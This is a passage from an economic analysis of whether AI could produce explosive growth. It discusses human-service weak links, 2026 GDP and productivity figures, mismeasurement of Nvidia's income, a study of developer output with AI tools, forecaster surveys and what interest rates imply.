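People may keep providing some services even if AI performs them better. Computers have played better chess than any person for decades, but people still watch human champions. They may also prefer human therapists, teachers and priests. These services would remain weak links however much AI improved, because customers would be paying for a human being.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would insist on human workers for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between goods (σ) of 0.7, they calculate that output could rise 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold before those tasks hold it back. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the gain is far smaller but still large.

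| Tasks for which customers insist on a person | Output if displaced workers move into them (today = 1) | Output if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 27 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 7 | 1.8 |

(Own calculations at σ = 0.3, with unlimited AI output in all other tasks.)

In the middle column, even a 25% share would allow more than seven years of 30% growth. People might well move into these jobs, since a former accountant can become a carer or a music teacher. A preference for human service is therefore more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it.

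The paper is inconsistent about what happens if 25% of tasks are left to people. Its section on unreliable AI says this could plausibly block explosive growth if σ were about one third. In its section on preferences, the same values give an eightfold rise in output, which the paper calls enough for explosive growth if it happens within a decade (within eight years, by this report's arithmetic). Whether the rise is explosive depends on how soon AI takes over the other 75% of tasks and whether people can move into the jobs that remain.

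## What output figures and forecasts show so far

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, as Kurtenbach reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Oil and gas have become much more expensive, and the IMF's economists think the AI boom is making up for some of the damage.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, and a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows only 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025. Growth over the four quarters to September 2026 was about 2.2%, which is ordinary for a year (own arithmetic, averaging 0.2%, 2.1%, 2.2% and 4.3%).

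American output per hour worked rose by 2.4% over the same period, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), slightly more than the first estimate in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous 12 years and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered to its postwar average, but AI can't explain all of the recovery, because the period includes three years before ChatGPT came out.

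In the same release, workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That does fit automation, but the share can also fall when firms raise prices to increase profits, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Whether growth should have sped up by now

Neither side's main argument implies much acceleration by 2026. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation shows almost no acceleration before 2040, and Acemoglu estimates an effect too small to see in national statistics. But output figures and forecasts count against two of the faster simulations. Jones and Tonetti's fast version already puts growth at 4.2% in 2020, and *GATE* predicts 23% for 2027, when the IMF expects 3.4%.

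The argument that AI could drive explosive growth by fully substituting for human workers depends on how many digital workers are running. At the end of 2025, the chips that the five leading AI developers used to serve customers could have run about 44 million (3 million H100 equivalents at about 15 workers each). If each had done as much as an average human worker, world output would have been 0.7% higher. An oil shock could easily hide a gain of that size spread over several years.

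If the number of digital workers grows with the compute stock, the same calculation gives an output gain of 2.0% by the end of 2026 and 4.8% by the end of 2027. (This is our own arithmetic, which assumes that the number of digital workers grows from 44 million by 2.7-fold and then 2.5-fold, with 3.6 billion human workers and a labour exponent of 0.6.) If world growth is still near 3% in 2028 and no new shock explains it, the chips are probably doing much less useful work than estimated from token counts.

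### Building data centres and using them

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its chips then sit idle. Such growth shows that companies expect AI to be useful, but not that AI has made anyone more productive.

Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of about 0.7% in 2015 to 2022 (Juniewicz 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). Spread over roughly three years, that increase added a little over 0.2 percentage points a year to GDP growth, before subtracting imports (own arithmetic). Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so its contribution would fall to zero if it stayed at today's level.

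Other estimates vary widely because they measure different things. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He did not conclude that growth would have been close to zero without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have replaced about half of what AI added.

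The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that AI investment accounted for nearly a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). It also estimated that rising technology shares added another 0.3 percentage points by encouraging households to spend more. Households could cut that spending if share prices fell, even if AI kept improving.

Imports offset much of the AI buildout's contribution to GDP growth. Federal Reserve economists estimate that the buildout added 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and only 0.14 points after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

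### The income that GDP misses

Part of that subtraction is a mistake. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures have understated recent US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, because they leave out most of what Nvidia earns by designing chips.

Suppose Nvidia pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make a chip, then sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company that builds servers. An American data centre buys the finished server for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in the United States, but the statistics record none of it.

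| For each chip | Correct entry | Actual entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports, Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Added to American GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Nvidia sells its chips when they are already abroad, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis told Epoch AI that customs documents don't record these sales, so no export is counted. The factory doesn't pay Nvidia for the design either, which means there is no export of intellectual property to count. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's earnings out of its own GDP, so they are also missing from gross world product.

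The explanation is convincing, though the 0.3 points are an approximation based on the operating income Nvidia books in the United States. Adding them would raise growth over the past year from about 2.2% to 2.5%. Ordinary revisions can be larger. In August, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, and the agency now puts it at 2.2%. The correction to world growth is less than 0.1 points, since the United States produces little more than a quarter of GWP.

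Epoch AI calculates that the gap could approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially. A gap that large would matter a great deal to anyone watching for an acceleration in growth. But the missing income comes from selling chips, so even a perfect correction would not measure what customers achieve with them.

AI's own output is harder to measure. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) value American AI output at about $250 billion in 2025. They estimate that it is growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality, so a better answer counts as more output. By the usual approximation, a sector of that size (0.8% of a $31 trillion GDP) that grew 27-fold in a year would add 2.6 percentage points to GDP growth (own arithmetic: 0.8% × ln 27).

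Official growth rates don't show this jump, and much of it shouldn't appear in them. When a law firm buys AI, GDP counts the legal services sold to clients but doesn't count the AI separately. The extra answers may also be worth far less than the first ones. For example, a student who can ask 27 times as many questions for the same money doesn't learn 27 times as much.

### From code to software people use

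Software developers adopted AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

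| What developers produce | Amount with AI tools (without = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes, called commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The number of new iPhone apps grew from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps, measured by downloads or ratings in their first three months, did not rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

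Someone still has to review the code AI writes, test it and find customers, which favours the weak-links position. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. They derive that value from autocomplete alone, using a very simplified model with the same σ at every stage.

Optimists can point to the same study's finding that agents that work alongside programmers raised commits and submitted changes considerably more than the model fitted to autocomplete predicts, apparently because these newer tools also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues accept that the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of those stages. Flat downloads could also mean people have no more time for apps, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

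Even a complete success here would be hard to detect in GDP. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so 30% more releases, each worth as much as before, would give output a one-time increase of 0.6% (own arithmetic). The study's main contribution is showing that a large gain in one task can lead to almost no gain in what reaches customers.

### What forecasters expect

Most economists expect this pattern to last. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast average annual US real GDP growth over five-year periods, first with no conditions and then assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario,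 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no higher cost and with equal reliability, although firms may be slow to adopt it.

| Forecasts for 2045–2049 | Median growth | Median if AI progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
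| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expected growth of only 3.3% a year in 2025–2029 even if it happened. The reason they gave most often was slow adoption, followed by obstacles such as ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues find that forecasters disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

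The economists' answers imply that rapid AI progress would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their main forecast. That is remarkably little for AI that outperforms people at most physical and office work. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 19% gain from automating cognitive work alone, assuming that σ is 0.3 and displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. Either the economists expect adoption to take decades, or they haven't fully thought through what the scenario would mean.

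A 10% average over five years is also a different event from explosive growth. If output grew by 30% in one year and by 3% in each of the other four, the average would be 7.9% (own arithmetic), below the forecast's 10% threshold. These probabilities are therefore informative about a sustained boom but might not cover a short surge.

Only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists the researchers contacted (3%) completed the survey, and the final sample includes only two of the well-known economists they sought. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little. The survey closed before the large rise in AI scores on paid freelance projects during 2026.

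A public statement five months later sounds much more dramatic. Its signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement on 13 July with more than 200 signatures from economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Within days it had almost 2,000, according to Axios, including those of Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who rarely agree about politics.

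The statement uses "may" and "could", and gives neither a growth rate nor a probability. Acemoglu endorsed it despite his very low estimate for the next decade. Economists could honestly sign it whether they think explosive growth is likely or give it a 5% chance, so the signatures show widespread concern but don't establish how fast output will grow.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, and interest rates offer a way to infer what they expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. The standard formula is

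real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption per person

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% implies a rate of 3% after inflation, and expected growth of 30% implies 31%. No rich country's government pays anything close to 31% on long-term bonds. Yields have been rising, and the IMF lists them among the risks to the world economy, but inflation and heavy government borrowing can explain a rise without any AI boom.

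Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain, but much weaker evidence against a modest chance of it. Suppose a bond pays $100 in 20 years, and investors see a 10% chance that growth will explode before then. If it did, they would be so rich that another $100 would mean almost nothing to them. This possibility lowers the bond's value today by at most 10%, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.5 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by up to 3.5 points (own arithmetic: ln(1/0.9) ÷ 20 and ln(1/0.5) ÷ 20). Davidson's estimate of a more than 10% chance this century could therefore be right without clearly affecting bond prices.

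Investors may also be wrong, and a trader who thinks so could have to wait many years to profit. The formula also depends on how much savers expect their own consumption to be. An accountant who expects AI to take her job has good reason to save more now, and such saving pushes interest rates down even if the economy is about to boom.
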